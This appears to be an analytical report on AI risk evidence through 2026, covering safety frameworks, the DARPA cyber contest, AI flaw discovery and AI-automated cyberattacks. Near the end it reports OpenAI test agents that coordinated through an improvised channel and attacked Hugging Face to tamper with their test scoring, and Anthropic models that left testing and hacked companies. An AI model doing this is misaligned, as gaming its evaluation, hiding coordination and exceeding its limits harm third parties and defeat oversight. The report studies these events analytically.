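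Every company fell short on the same seven criteria. In particular, none gave an example question, fully explained how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or said which results would have changed its conclusion. Unless a company states beforehand which results would rule the threshold out, readers cannot tell whether its conclusion of "could not rule out" followed from the results, or whether it has relaxed its standard from one model to the next.

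Companies have some good reasons to withhold details of their tests. A sample question could reveal something dangerous, and a published test can end up in a later model's training data, which would inflate that model's score. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single question with the sensitive parts removed. They acknowledge that Anthropic publishes a threshold for each benchmark and that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally.

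Their study also has limits. All three authors had helped write the standard, and applying it required judgement, though they invited the companies to dispute their assessments. Of the three reports, only Anthropic's covers one of the models to which the new safeguards applied. The authors chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so reporting elsewhere in the industry was probably worse. The standard covers only benchmarks, not trials with novices or red-teaming, which had more influence on some of the 2025 decisions, and it does not assess safeguards.

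Developers can also publish reports too late to inform decisions to use a model. Fortune (2025) found in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the card for Deep Research, an earlier product, weeks after launch.

### What became of the commitments in 2026

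Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version dropped that commitment. Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

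Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on the risks from all the company's models, and outside review. It also separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do itself. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

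The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people outside Anthropic concluded the company had broken its word, and that some decided no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone involved in the policy, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, especially if other developers did not make similar commitments.

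The defence is correct about the text, but it supports the critics' larger point. A promise to pause matters most when competition discourages pausing, and Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing the promise. The April revision leaves the company free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate but does not oblige it to. A later revision added some outside control by allowing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers.

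The biological safeguards remain in place after Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy. Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy still has a section on the level 2 and level 3 protections, and in May 2026 the company revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The rewrite mainly affects what Anthropic has promised to do if a future model becomes too capable for its safeguards.

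OpenAI has extended its biological safeguards to more of its products. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of its faster Instant models to be treated as High capability in biology, a label OpenAI had first used for one specialised agent. Safeguards on its newest models may also be less disruptive than Anthropic's were in 2025. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra imply that the model refused about 7% of the questions on the Virology Capabilities Test, though this figure may not include questions that separate classifiers blocked.

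Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) confirms that the company has kept CBRN risks in its framework. In September 2025 the company narrowed its critical levels to the most serious threats, but said it would continue to add protections before a model reached those levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added another category, "tracked capability levels", in some areas.

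Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* also makes a version of the argument about competition, stating that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt similar ones. This is largely true of safeguards against misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. But a company's safeguards still help, and matter most, when its model is much more capable than the alternatives.

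Legislation could address both companies' concern about competitors. GovAI reports that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, so the May 2025 complaint that the United States had no binding rules is partly out of date. But where such laws rely on a company's own framework, the company still chooses the threshold.

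## The DARPA contest and AI discovery of software flaws

Researchers can measure some cyber abilities more directly than biological ones. They can plant flaws in a copy of a real program, give the copy to an AI system and count how many it finds, without endangering anyone. The US defence agency DARPA did this on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The best-known cyber figure in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which comes partly from this contest, is wrong.

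### How the contest worked

Forty-two teams competed in the semi-final in 2024, and seven reached the final. Each had built a "cyber reasoning system", which combines AI models with conventional testing software and works without human help. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours on open-source programs written in C and Java, and many of these programs are important to infrastructure or healthcare. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that they could not have been in the AI models' training data. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models.

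In some tasks a system had to search a whole program for flaws, and in others only a recent change to the program. To get credit for a flaw, it had to supply an input that made the program crash or misbehave.

The scoring rewarded repair well above discovery. *SoK*, a detailed analysis of the final by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang group that tested novices in biology), reports that a proven flaw earned up to 2 points, a working repair up to 6, and correctly linking the two up to 4 more. A system could therefore earn up to 12 points for finding a flaw, repairing it and linking the two, but only 2 for finding it alone. Most points gradually fell to half their value by the deadline.

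Teams also lost points for incorrect submissions. The organisers multiplied each task's score by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a team's submissions that were correct. A team lost 13% of its score if 40% of its submissions were correct, and almost nothing if 90% were.

Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, presented the final scores at the award ceremony (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*).

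| Team | Total score | Discovery points | Repair points | Correct submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 91% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 89% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 44% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 54% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 95% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 89% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 43% |

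The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest discovery score but finished sixth, because a bug stopped it from submitting most of its repairs.

### The 77% and the top 5%

Bengio and colleagues write in their key findings that one AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, "placing it in the top 5%" of more than 400 mostly human teams. They merge results from two contests, and the 77% was the combined result of seven systems, not one.

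The 77% figure is the combined result of the seven finalists, which together found 54 of the 70 planted flaws. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, found 43. No human teams competed against the systems, and there were seven finalists, not 400.

DARPA has since lowered the total number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. According to an editor's note on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the contest's administrator reviewed the count and corrected it. The number found stayed at 54, so the share rose to 86%. The note gives no reason for removing the other seven.

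| Result | Flaws | Share of 70 | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one system | 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Found by Atlantis | 43 | 61% | 68% |
| Repaired by at least one system | 43 | 61% | 68% |

The older total still appears in Cybersecurity Dive's report from the ceremony and in a DARPA podcast about the contest. DARPA's revised announcement also misstates the share of identified flaws that the teams repaired as 68%. The 43 flaws they repaired were 68% of those planted and 80% of those identified.

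The top-5% rank comes from AI vs. Humans, a capture-the-flag contest that the research group Palisade Research held with the training company Hack The Box in March 2025. In capture-the-flag contests, teams solve staged security puzzles for points. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered and that the best AI agent came 20th, solving 19 of the 20 puzzles.

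That result is less impressive than it sounds, because only 158 of the 403 teams solved anything, and the agent was in the top 13% of those. The organisers also limited the contest to two kinds of puzzle that an agent could solve on its own computer, and set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half. However, four of the seven AI agents solved 19 puzzles, so the contest was too easy to show how good they were.

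The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report mentions only the top-5% rank, so it avoids the error. The full report's main discussion repeats part of the error by attributing the 77% to "one AI system". The February 2026 text contains no correction.

The mistake does not undermine the report's broader finding that AI is good at discovering flaws, since even Atlantis alone found most of them. But a reader would conclude that an AI agent had beaten about 95% of human teams at finding flaws in real software. Nobody made that comparison, and the human teams were solving puzzles in a different contest.

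### What AI added to conventional testing

Software companies have long used automated tools to search for flaws. The standard method is fuzzing, in which a tool repeatedly runs a program on altered inputs and records which ones make it fail. All seven finalists used fuzzing alongside AI models, so the total of 54 does not measure the AI's contribution.

To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzing tool on the same programs. In three attempts of up to six hours, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, which tend to need more elaborate inputs.

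The finalists found 54 flaws, including 22 that the fuzzing tool missed. The other 32 must be among the 34 that the tool could find. No finalist found the remaining two, and neither the finalists nor the tool found another seven.

The comparison favoured the fuzzing tool because Zhang and colleagues pointed it at the right part of each program, while the finalists had to divide their effort among up to 50 parts. The organisers had also deliberately made many of the C flaws easy to find, to test repair. The figure of 34 is therefore not an estimate of how many flaws fuzzing would find in ordinary software.

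The other 22 flaws are the best available measure of what AI added. Zhang and colleagues attribute them mainly to language models, which could read the code, work out what kind of input a program required and meet conditions that random changes to the input would almost never satisfy. One team used only fuzzing and language models and still found several of these flaws. But 15 of the 22 were in tasks where the system had to examine only a recent change to the code, so the models did much better when the task showed roughly where to look.

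Reliability mattered more to the ranking than clever techniques. The systems in second and third place stopped working after the third and fourth of the seven phases, while Atlantis kept scoring to the end. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. Without the penalty for wrong submissions, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits to second place.

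Team Atlanta reports that, a few hours before the deadline, it noticed that its system would not repair any file with "fuzz" in its path. The rule was meant to protect testing files, but the organisers had also put "fuzz" in the names of the practice projects. The team fixed the rule, and later learned that the names used in the final would not have triggered it.

Members of Team Atlanta and other finalist teams wrote the analysis with employees of the company that helped run the contest. They had access to records that outsiders lacked, but the winners also benefit from an emphasis on reliability. The main evidence for this emphasis is still hard to dispute, because two of the leading systems stopped and the contest's logs show no activity from them afterward.

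### Repairs and real flaws

Repairs turned out to be harder to judge than discoveries. A crash proves that a flaw exists, but a repair that stops the crash may still leave the program unsafe or break its normal functions.

Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, along with proof of each one. Its repairs for 53 of the flaws passed every automatic check. Two reviewers examined these repairs by hand and rejected the ones for 20 of the 53 flaws. Some of the rejected repairs hid the symptom without fixing the cause, while others changed what the program did. A simpler agent specialised in security did slightly worse.

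The AI models for this experiment cost about $340, and checking the repairs took two weeks of human work. Among the finalists, about 84% of Atlantis's repairs were correct, compared with 32% of Theori's and 23% of Fuzzing Brain's.

The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems repaired 12. These are stronger evidence than the planted flaws because developers had overlooked them in software that people use. But most of those in Java programs made the program run out of memory or stack space, which usually crashes it without giving an attacker control.

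DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. This figure counts every find, repair, assessment and link as a separate task, so it understates the cost of discovery. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 in the final, or roughly $2,400 for each planted flaw it found. That excludes two years of development, but is still small compared with the largest rewards companies pay for reports of serious flaws, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

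In his presentation, Carney also distinguished bugs from vulnerabilities, saying that a vulnerability is sometimes a bug on which someone has spent an unreasonable amount of time. The contest tested only the beginning of that work. The systems had the programs' source code and ready-made testing tools, and they did not have to turn a crash into a usable attack. Bengio and colleagues warn that results with source code do not reliably carry over to cases where an attacker cannot see it.

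### Other tests and the models of 2026

The report's main example from outside a contest is Google's AI agent Big Sleep, which helped identify a critical flaw in a database engine that many products use. This single success shows that AI can find a serious flaw in important software, but not how often the agent fails or raises false alarms.

Benchmarks cover more cases. CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real software, and Bengio and colleagues chart rising scores on it and on three other cyber benchmarks. The flaws CyberGym uses are already public, so some may have been in the models' training data and inflated the scores.

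Benchmarks can also understate ability. Petrov and Volkov describe a Meta test on which models succeeded 5% of the time with one type of flaw. When researchers at Google changed the software around the models, the rate rose to 100%. A low score may therefore reflect the tester's effort as much as the model's limits.

AI models' results in capture-the-flag contests in 2025 depended heavily on difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that one model placed in the top 3% in picoCTF, a high-school-level contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one. The model was Claude, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), often placed in the top quarter but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest problems. Anthropic also reports that Claude came sixth of nine in a network-defense contest against student teams.

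Results were similar at a larger contest, Cyber Apocalypse, in March 2025, where the best AI agent solved 20 of 62 puzzles and came 859th among 8,129 registered teams. Petrov and Volkov estimate that AI could at the time solve about half of the puzzles that took a typical participant an hour.

These results are now old. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had improved further on capture-the-flag puzzles and significantly on simulated attacks with many steps, which had been difficult for earlier models.

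RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* compares what people could do before and after coding agents spread. In an earlier study, RAND gave participants eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025, and both novices and people with some technical background found the harder puzzles very difficult. RAND now finds that people without cyber expertise can solve all of those puzzles with an agent such as Claude Code.

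This change is much clearer than any that laboratory trials have found for novices in biology. One reason is that an agent can carry out the whole task on a computer, so the user's skill matters less. Solutions to older puzzles may have been in the newer models' training data, so the result still calls for some caution. RAND also points out that tests of attack alone don't measure any benefit defenders get from the same tools.

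### The surge in recorded flaws

By August 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database had registered 45,207 flaws since January, almost as many as in all of 2025, which was a record year (Olivier (2026), in *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*). In July, Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as in July 2025.

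The pace then increased. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by mid-November the organisations that assign numbers to flaws had recorded more than 100,000 that year, over twice the total for 2025. The figure comes from the security company VulnCheck, which believes researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. The August and November figures come from different counts, so comparing them may exaggerate the acceleration, but both are far above the previous year's.

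Most of the recorded flaws would have existed anyway, so the surge does not mean that software has become worse. Their discovery gives developers a chance to repair them. The count includes only disclosed flaws, and attackers have good reason to keep the ones they find secret. The surge therefore mainly reflects what companies and researchers are finding, and gives little idea of what attackers know.

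VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited 1.3% of AI-discovered flaws, about the same share as for flaws found by other methods, according to *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*. AI therefore does not seem to be finding flaws that are unusually useful to attackers. But if the share stays the same, finding more flaws would still mean that attackers exploit more of them. At 1.3%, they would exploit 650 out of 50,000 flaws and 1,300 out of 100,000. The share could also rise, because newly found flaws have had less time to attract attackers.

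### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Bengio and colleagues leave this question open, and AI developers and governments have given different answers. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said that the contest's tools would give defenders "a much-needed edge". A day later, Anthropic warned that AI might shift the balance towards attackers by making it easier to exploit basic flaws automatically. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders*, published in October 2025, described training Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be better at finding and fixing flaws, and urged defenders to start using AI.

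The best argument for defenders is that once a developer fixes a flaw and users install the fix, attackers can never use that flaw against them again. Defenders can also search a program for flaws before releasing it, and having the source code makes the search easier. If AI can find most of the flaws that attackers could find, a developer who uses it first will leave them far fewer to exploit.

But after finding a flaw, defenders still have to check the report, write a repair, make sure it breaks nothing else and release it, and then every user has to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works against a target that has not yet been updated. A published repair can even help attackers by revealing the flaw. State-linked groups already use AI to study published flaws, and Olivier reports that AI is shortening the time companies have to install fixes.

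Faster discovery could leave a program less safe for a while. Suppose the volunteers who maintain it receive 20 reports of flaws a month and can repair 20. If AI raises the number of reports to 60 and the volunteers still repair 20, the backlog grows by 40 a month. A similar AI tool could find every flaw in that backlog for an attacker.

AI can also speed up repair, and the DARPA contest is the best evidence that it does. The systems submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes. But many repairs that passed automatic checks were wrong, so a person still has to review them, and the contest did not address how long users take to install updates. Better models may reduce the delay from review, but they will do less about the delay in installation, which often depends on whether an organisation can tolerate an interruption to its systems.

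Defenders also face obstacles that attackers do not. There is no standard way to establish that an AI security tool is reliable. This matters to a hospital or a bank but not to a criminal, who can try again after a failure. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software and offered $1.4 million to help put them to use, but Zhang and colleagues note that the systems were designed for large cloud budgets and are hard for small teams to run. Some developers try to give defenders a head start by offering their strongest cyber models only to vetted organisations.

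The benefit of AI flaw discovery probably differs more from one defender to another than between defenders as a group and attackers. A large company that can test repairs quickly and update its customers' software automatically is likely to benefit, because it can remove flaws before attackers can use them. A small organisation with old software and few staff may be worse off, because it gains little from repairs it doesn't install, while attackers get better at using the flaws. The number of recorded flaws cannot show which effect is larger, but figures on how long flaws stay unrepaired and how many victims attackers reach in that time would be much more informative.

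## The 2025 espionage campaign and the automation of attacks

Finding a flaw is one stage of what security specialists call the cyberattack chain. An attacker surveys possible targets, chooses one and looks for a weakness, then obtains or writes the tools to exploit it and breaks in. The attacker then has to keep access long enough to steal data, extort money or do damage. Bengio and colleagues organise much of their cyber evidence around this chain, because AI can be good at one stage and poor at the next.

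Automating a whole attack is harder than automating its individual stages, because mistakes accumulate. Suppose an attack takes 50 actions and an AI system gets each one right 98% of the time. It would complete all 50 correctly in 36% of attempts (0.98⁵⁰). At 99.5% per action, the figure would be 78%. If the original system corrected half of its errors, it would finish about 61% of the time. Fairly small gains in reliability or error recovery can therefore make a system that usually fails succeed in most attempts.

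The benefit to the attacker also grows fastest as attacks approach full automation. If people must still supply 20% of the effort, the same staff can run at most five times as many attacks as before. At 10%, the maximum is ten times as many, and at zero, staff hours no longer limit the number of attacks.

### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

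According to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work and was active at nearly every stage of the attack. People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a target to breaking in, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Anthropic's *Disrupting AI espionage* estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

The percentage is imprecise because Anthropic does not define what it measures. The company inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests, but did not explain the calculation. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person's share of the time would be roughly 3–4%. The human share of actions would be even smaller, since Claude handled thousands of requests at the peak. But people's contribution could be much larger than 10–20% if measured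 by importance, because the attack would have stopped if nobody had approved the next stage. The figure is best read as Anthropic's judgement that people did a small but necessary part of the work.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally produced false results, such as login details that did not work or supposed secrets that were already public. The attackers had to check its output, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to full autonomy.

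However, an attacker with many targets can tolerate a high failure rate. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who tried 30 targets would expect three successes and have a 96% chance of at least one. Unreliability is a much greater handicap for an attacker who needs to get into one particular organisation.

### Doubts about the evidence

Outside researchers questioned both the evidence and the interpretation. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary on the University of Melbourne's website, objects that Anthropic left out details that good investigations usually include. The most important are indicators of compromise, technical traces that defenders can search for on their own networks. Without them, outsiders could not look for further victims or test the claim that China was responsible. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports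 that Anthropic made this attribution with "high confidence", but Anthropic's public account gives readers little basis for judging it.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes a related disagreement about how autonomous the operation was. Michal Wozniak, a security researcher, told the Guardian in November 2025 that Anthropic was describing "fancy automation, nothing else". His objection has some force against Anthropic's argument from speed. The company wrote that the pace of requests "proves" that the AI worked autonomously, but ordinary scanning software also works faster than any person, so we can infer from the speed that a machine did the work, but not how much of the decision-making it did.

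Anthropic gave a fuller account in June 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Claude adapted its approach when it encountered unexpected systems, and that a person directed the final removal of data. If this is accurate, the campaign involved more than a fixed script, and Wozniak's description is too dismissive. But the account still depends on Anthropic's own records.

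Anthropic's later reports are easier to check. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) lists indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage operation. Its attribution agrees with earlier public reporting on the group, and Microsoft had already described one of the methods involved. This gives some reason to trust Anthropic's investigators, though it does not confirm anything about GTG-1002. The 2025 case remains credible in outline, but the exact degree of automation rests on Anthropic's estimate alone.

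### How the International AI Safety Report uses the case

Bengio and colleagues treat the campaign as evidence that semi-autonomous attacks exist. They are careful with Anthropic's account, which outsiders could not check. In the passage, they do not repeat the company's attribution of the campaign to China or its claim that the case was the first of its kind.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes the lack of fully autonomous attacks to AI's failures on long sequences of steps, such as losing track of an operation. One of the four works cited for this dates from 2023, so its results describe models that were already old when the report came out.

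The espionage campaign also weakens this explanation. Anthropic reported that Claude's operations ran over several days and resumed without anyone reconstructing the earlier work. The attackers had built software around the model that helped keep track of progress. Models therefore lost track in tests partly because of how researchers had set up the tests, and attackers could reduce the problem without waiting for a better model.

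Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reported that experts had been saying for months that fully autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away. The Safety Report's statement that AI "cannot yet" carry out attacks autonomously was always likely to become outdated quickly.

### The other threat-intelligence reports

The November case is the most dramatic of several that AI companies have reported. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described criminals who used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). People were more closely involved in that operation than in the November one. OpenAI's reports from 2025 describe state-linked users and a covert influence operation that tried to generate content with its models.

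In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, reported finding malware that used AI while running to change its own behaviour. The group concluded that attackers had moved beyond using AI only to save time. Bengio and colleagues describe such malware as experimental. It usually depends on an outside AI service, so the provider can disable it by suspending the attacker's account.

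These reports are good evidence that attackers use AI, because several companies with different customers and methods found the same thing. They don't reliably show how common each use is, because each company sees mainly its own customers and publishes the cases it finds most striking. Anthropic acknowledges that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse".

Investigators can also misunderstand what they have found. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware. The program turned out to be a prototype from a university laboratory, SiliconANGLE reports, and nobody had used it in an attack.

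### Why a rise in attacks does not prove that AI caused it

Bengio and colleagues try not to read too much into such reports. For each of four kinds of activity, they record the trend separately from AI's likely contribution to it.

| Activity | Trend, 2024–2025 | AI's likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Very likely contributed |
| Influence operations | Sustained high level | Likely contributed |
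| Theft of data and login details | Increase | Limited, and likely secondary to other causes |
| Development of attack tools | Increase | Appears to have contributed, but likely secondary |

The row on theft shows why the separation matters. It includes both Microsoft's finding that attempts to steal login details rose by 23% and evidence that attackers used AI, such as a case in which someone relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software. Both can be true even if AI caused none of the increase.

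Suppose attackers made 2,000 attempts in each of two years. If defenders detected 50% of them in the first year and better software let them detect 61.5% in the second, recorded attempts would rise by 23%, from 1,000 to 1,230, although the actual number had not changed. AI might even have improved the detection. A real increase could also have causes other than AI, such as a new market for stolen data or more criminals.

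However, Bengio and colleagues think some attackers would probably not have acted without AI. AI could therefore matter a great deal to particular victims while explaining little of the overall trend.

The trends also vary in quality. The row on influence operations quotes a US intelligence assessment's forecast that such activity will continue and become more sophisticated, but a forecast cannot show what happened between 2024 and 2025.

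Better evidence would compare similar attackers with and without AI, or the same attackers before and after they adopted it. A finding from August 2026 comes closer to this. Chinese state-sponsored groups that use AI can now launch more than twice as many attacks as before, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #80*. The groups mostly use DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is cheaper and refuses fewer requests than its American rivals. Following particular groups avoids some of the problems with worldwide totals, but the groups could also have received more staff or more ambitious orders in the same period.

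### What attackers were asking AI to do by 2026

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified 13,873 observed actions under MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines the attacker's apparent intent and skill, the help the model could give, and the actual or possible harm.

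Most of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, usually malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Bengio and colleagues' description of AI as an assistant for separate tasks therefore still fitted most of the misuse Anthropic could see.

But the share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues also observed somewhat more use of AI for tasks that imply an attacker is already inside a network.

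This increase has several possible explanations. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's detection may have improved, and they included only accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail. The score also gives extra points for using tools that can automate actions, so a shift towards coding agents could raise it. But Guru and colleagues found similar risk profiles among users of different tools, so that shift is less likely to explain the whole increase. The percentages are shares of a selected group, so they don't measure how fast the total number of attackers is growing.

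Skill was a weak guide to risk. When Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the risk score, its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a guide. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage after another.

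By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in its report. AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft that reached more than 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours. As in 2025, people generally chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

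### Tests on simulated corporate networks

Company reports describe what attackers have done with the models available to them, while tests on simulated networks can show what newer models might do. In these tests, researchers build an imitation of a company's computer network, give a model a goal and record how far through the attack chain it gets. Unlike a capture-the-flag puzzle, such a test requires the model to use what it learned at one stage in the next.

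The older models had failed at long sequences, so Claude Mythos Preview's progress in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of this kind is directly relevant to the report's explanation for the lack of autonomous attacks.

Simulations leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. Their designers have to make sure that a route to the goal exists, but a real network may have none. If nobody in the simulation is watching for intruders, a model can also act conspicuously without being caught. These tests are therefore much better evidence that models can sustain a long attack than that they can defeat an alert defender.

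Attackers in known cases have also not used the models that performed best in such tests. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models in the period covered by its September report. The cases it described involved its less capable models, so attackers had automated much of their work without access to the best systems.

### Attacks with nobody at the keyboard

In July 2026, five months after the report's publication, the security firm Sysdig announced the first apparent exception to its finding, a case Sysdig named JadePuffer. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026), an AI agent broke into a system, moved through it, encrypted data and demanded payment without anyone directing it. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and corrected it in 31 seconds. Bengio and colleagues had cited failure to recover from simple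 errors as one of the weaknesses of AI agents.

The agent then made a more serious mistake. It never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. This is bad for an extortionist's business, because victims have less reason to pay criminals who cannot restore their files, but it also made the attack worse for the victim. An autonomous attack can therefore do lasting damage even when the agent carries it out badly.

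Other evidence from 2026 was less clear. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker whose AI agent selected targets and started attacks by itself, but the confirmed damage came from attacks that the person carried out manually. In September, Google said it had not observed an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Sysdig had already announced JadePuffer by then, so Google and Sysdig either had different standards or were each describing only what they had seen.

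Google changed its assessment on 16 November 2026. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts now believe Russian-speaking hackers carried out an attack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. The system used several AI agents to study newly released software patches, work out which flaws they fixed and attack computers that had not yet installed them. Data on a server used in the operation suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

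Google calls this the first such attack, although Sysdig had made a similar claim four months earlier. It matters more that two companies have independently reported such an attack than which came first. The evidence about who was responsible is weaker. Google relies on Russian-language comments in the code and has not named a group or government.

People still built the "fully automated" system, supplied it with AI models and decided to start it. Computer worms have spread without human direction for decades, but a traditional worm can use only the methods its author gave it. The system Google described could produce a new attack when a new flaw became public. This removes the delay while a person studies the flaw, so defenders have less time to install a fix.

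The same system was easy to detect. Google found that such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave many traces. That would be a problem for a spy who hopes to stay in a ministry's network for a year, but perhaps not for a criminal who wants to reach thousands of poorly maintained websites. GTG-1002's targets were more like the ministry, and people kept control of the important decisions in that campaign. Full automation may therefore spread first among attackers who care most about reaching many targets.

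Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase is not clear evidence that AI is helping attackers, because defenders have become better at discovering such attacks, partly with AI. Microsoft's figures on stolen logins have the same weakness. Otto also reports that after one pair of flaws became public in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days, and most of them did not work. AI had probably produced many of them, so the number of attack programs can increase much more than the real danger does.

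When the International AI Safety Report was completed, it was right that nobody had reported an attack carried out autonomously from beginning to end. Such an attack has since been reported, and the stronger claim that AI cannot carry one out is now wrong. The report's description of people and AI working together still fits most known operations, although the people involved do less than they did in 2025.

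### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of cyber ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It is the largest known example of AI agents attacking a real company, and no criminal or spy was involved. More than 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through a channel they had improvised, and over 700 joined the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They were mainly looking for a way to interfere with the automatic scoring of their test. OpenAI took a week to realise what was happening.

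The incident is strong evidence of autonomy because the agents kept a complicated operation going against a real organisation without a person choosing the target, approving the break-in or dividing up the work. The evidence is also better than in most threat-intelligence cases because two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated part of the incident and published their own assessment.

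The incident was a malfunction, however, rather than misuse, because no person asked for the attack or wanted it. Bengio and colleagues discuss malfunctions separately from malicious use. A developer can try to stop misuse by checking who its customers are and closing attackers' accounts, but those measures don't apply here because the agents belonged to the developer itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic's models had also left internal testing and hacked companies, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

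## Attacks on critical infrastructure

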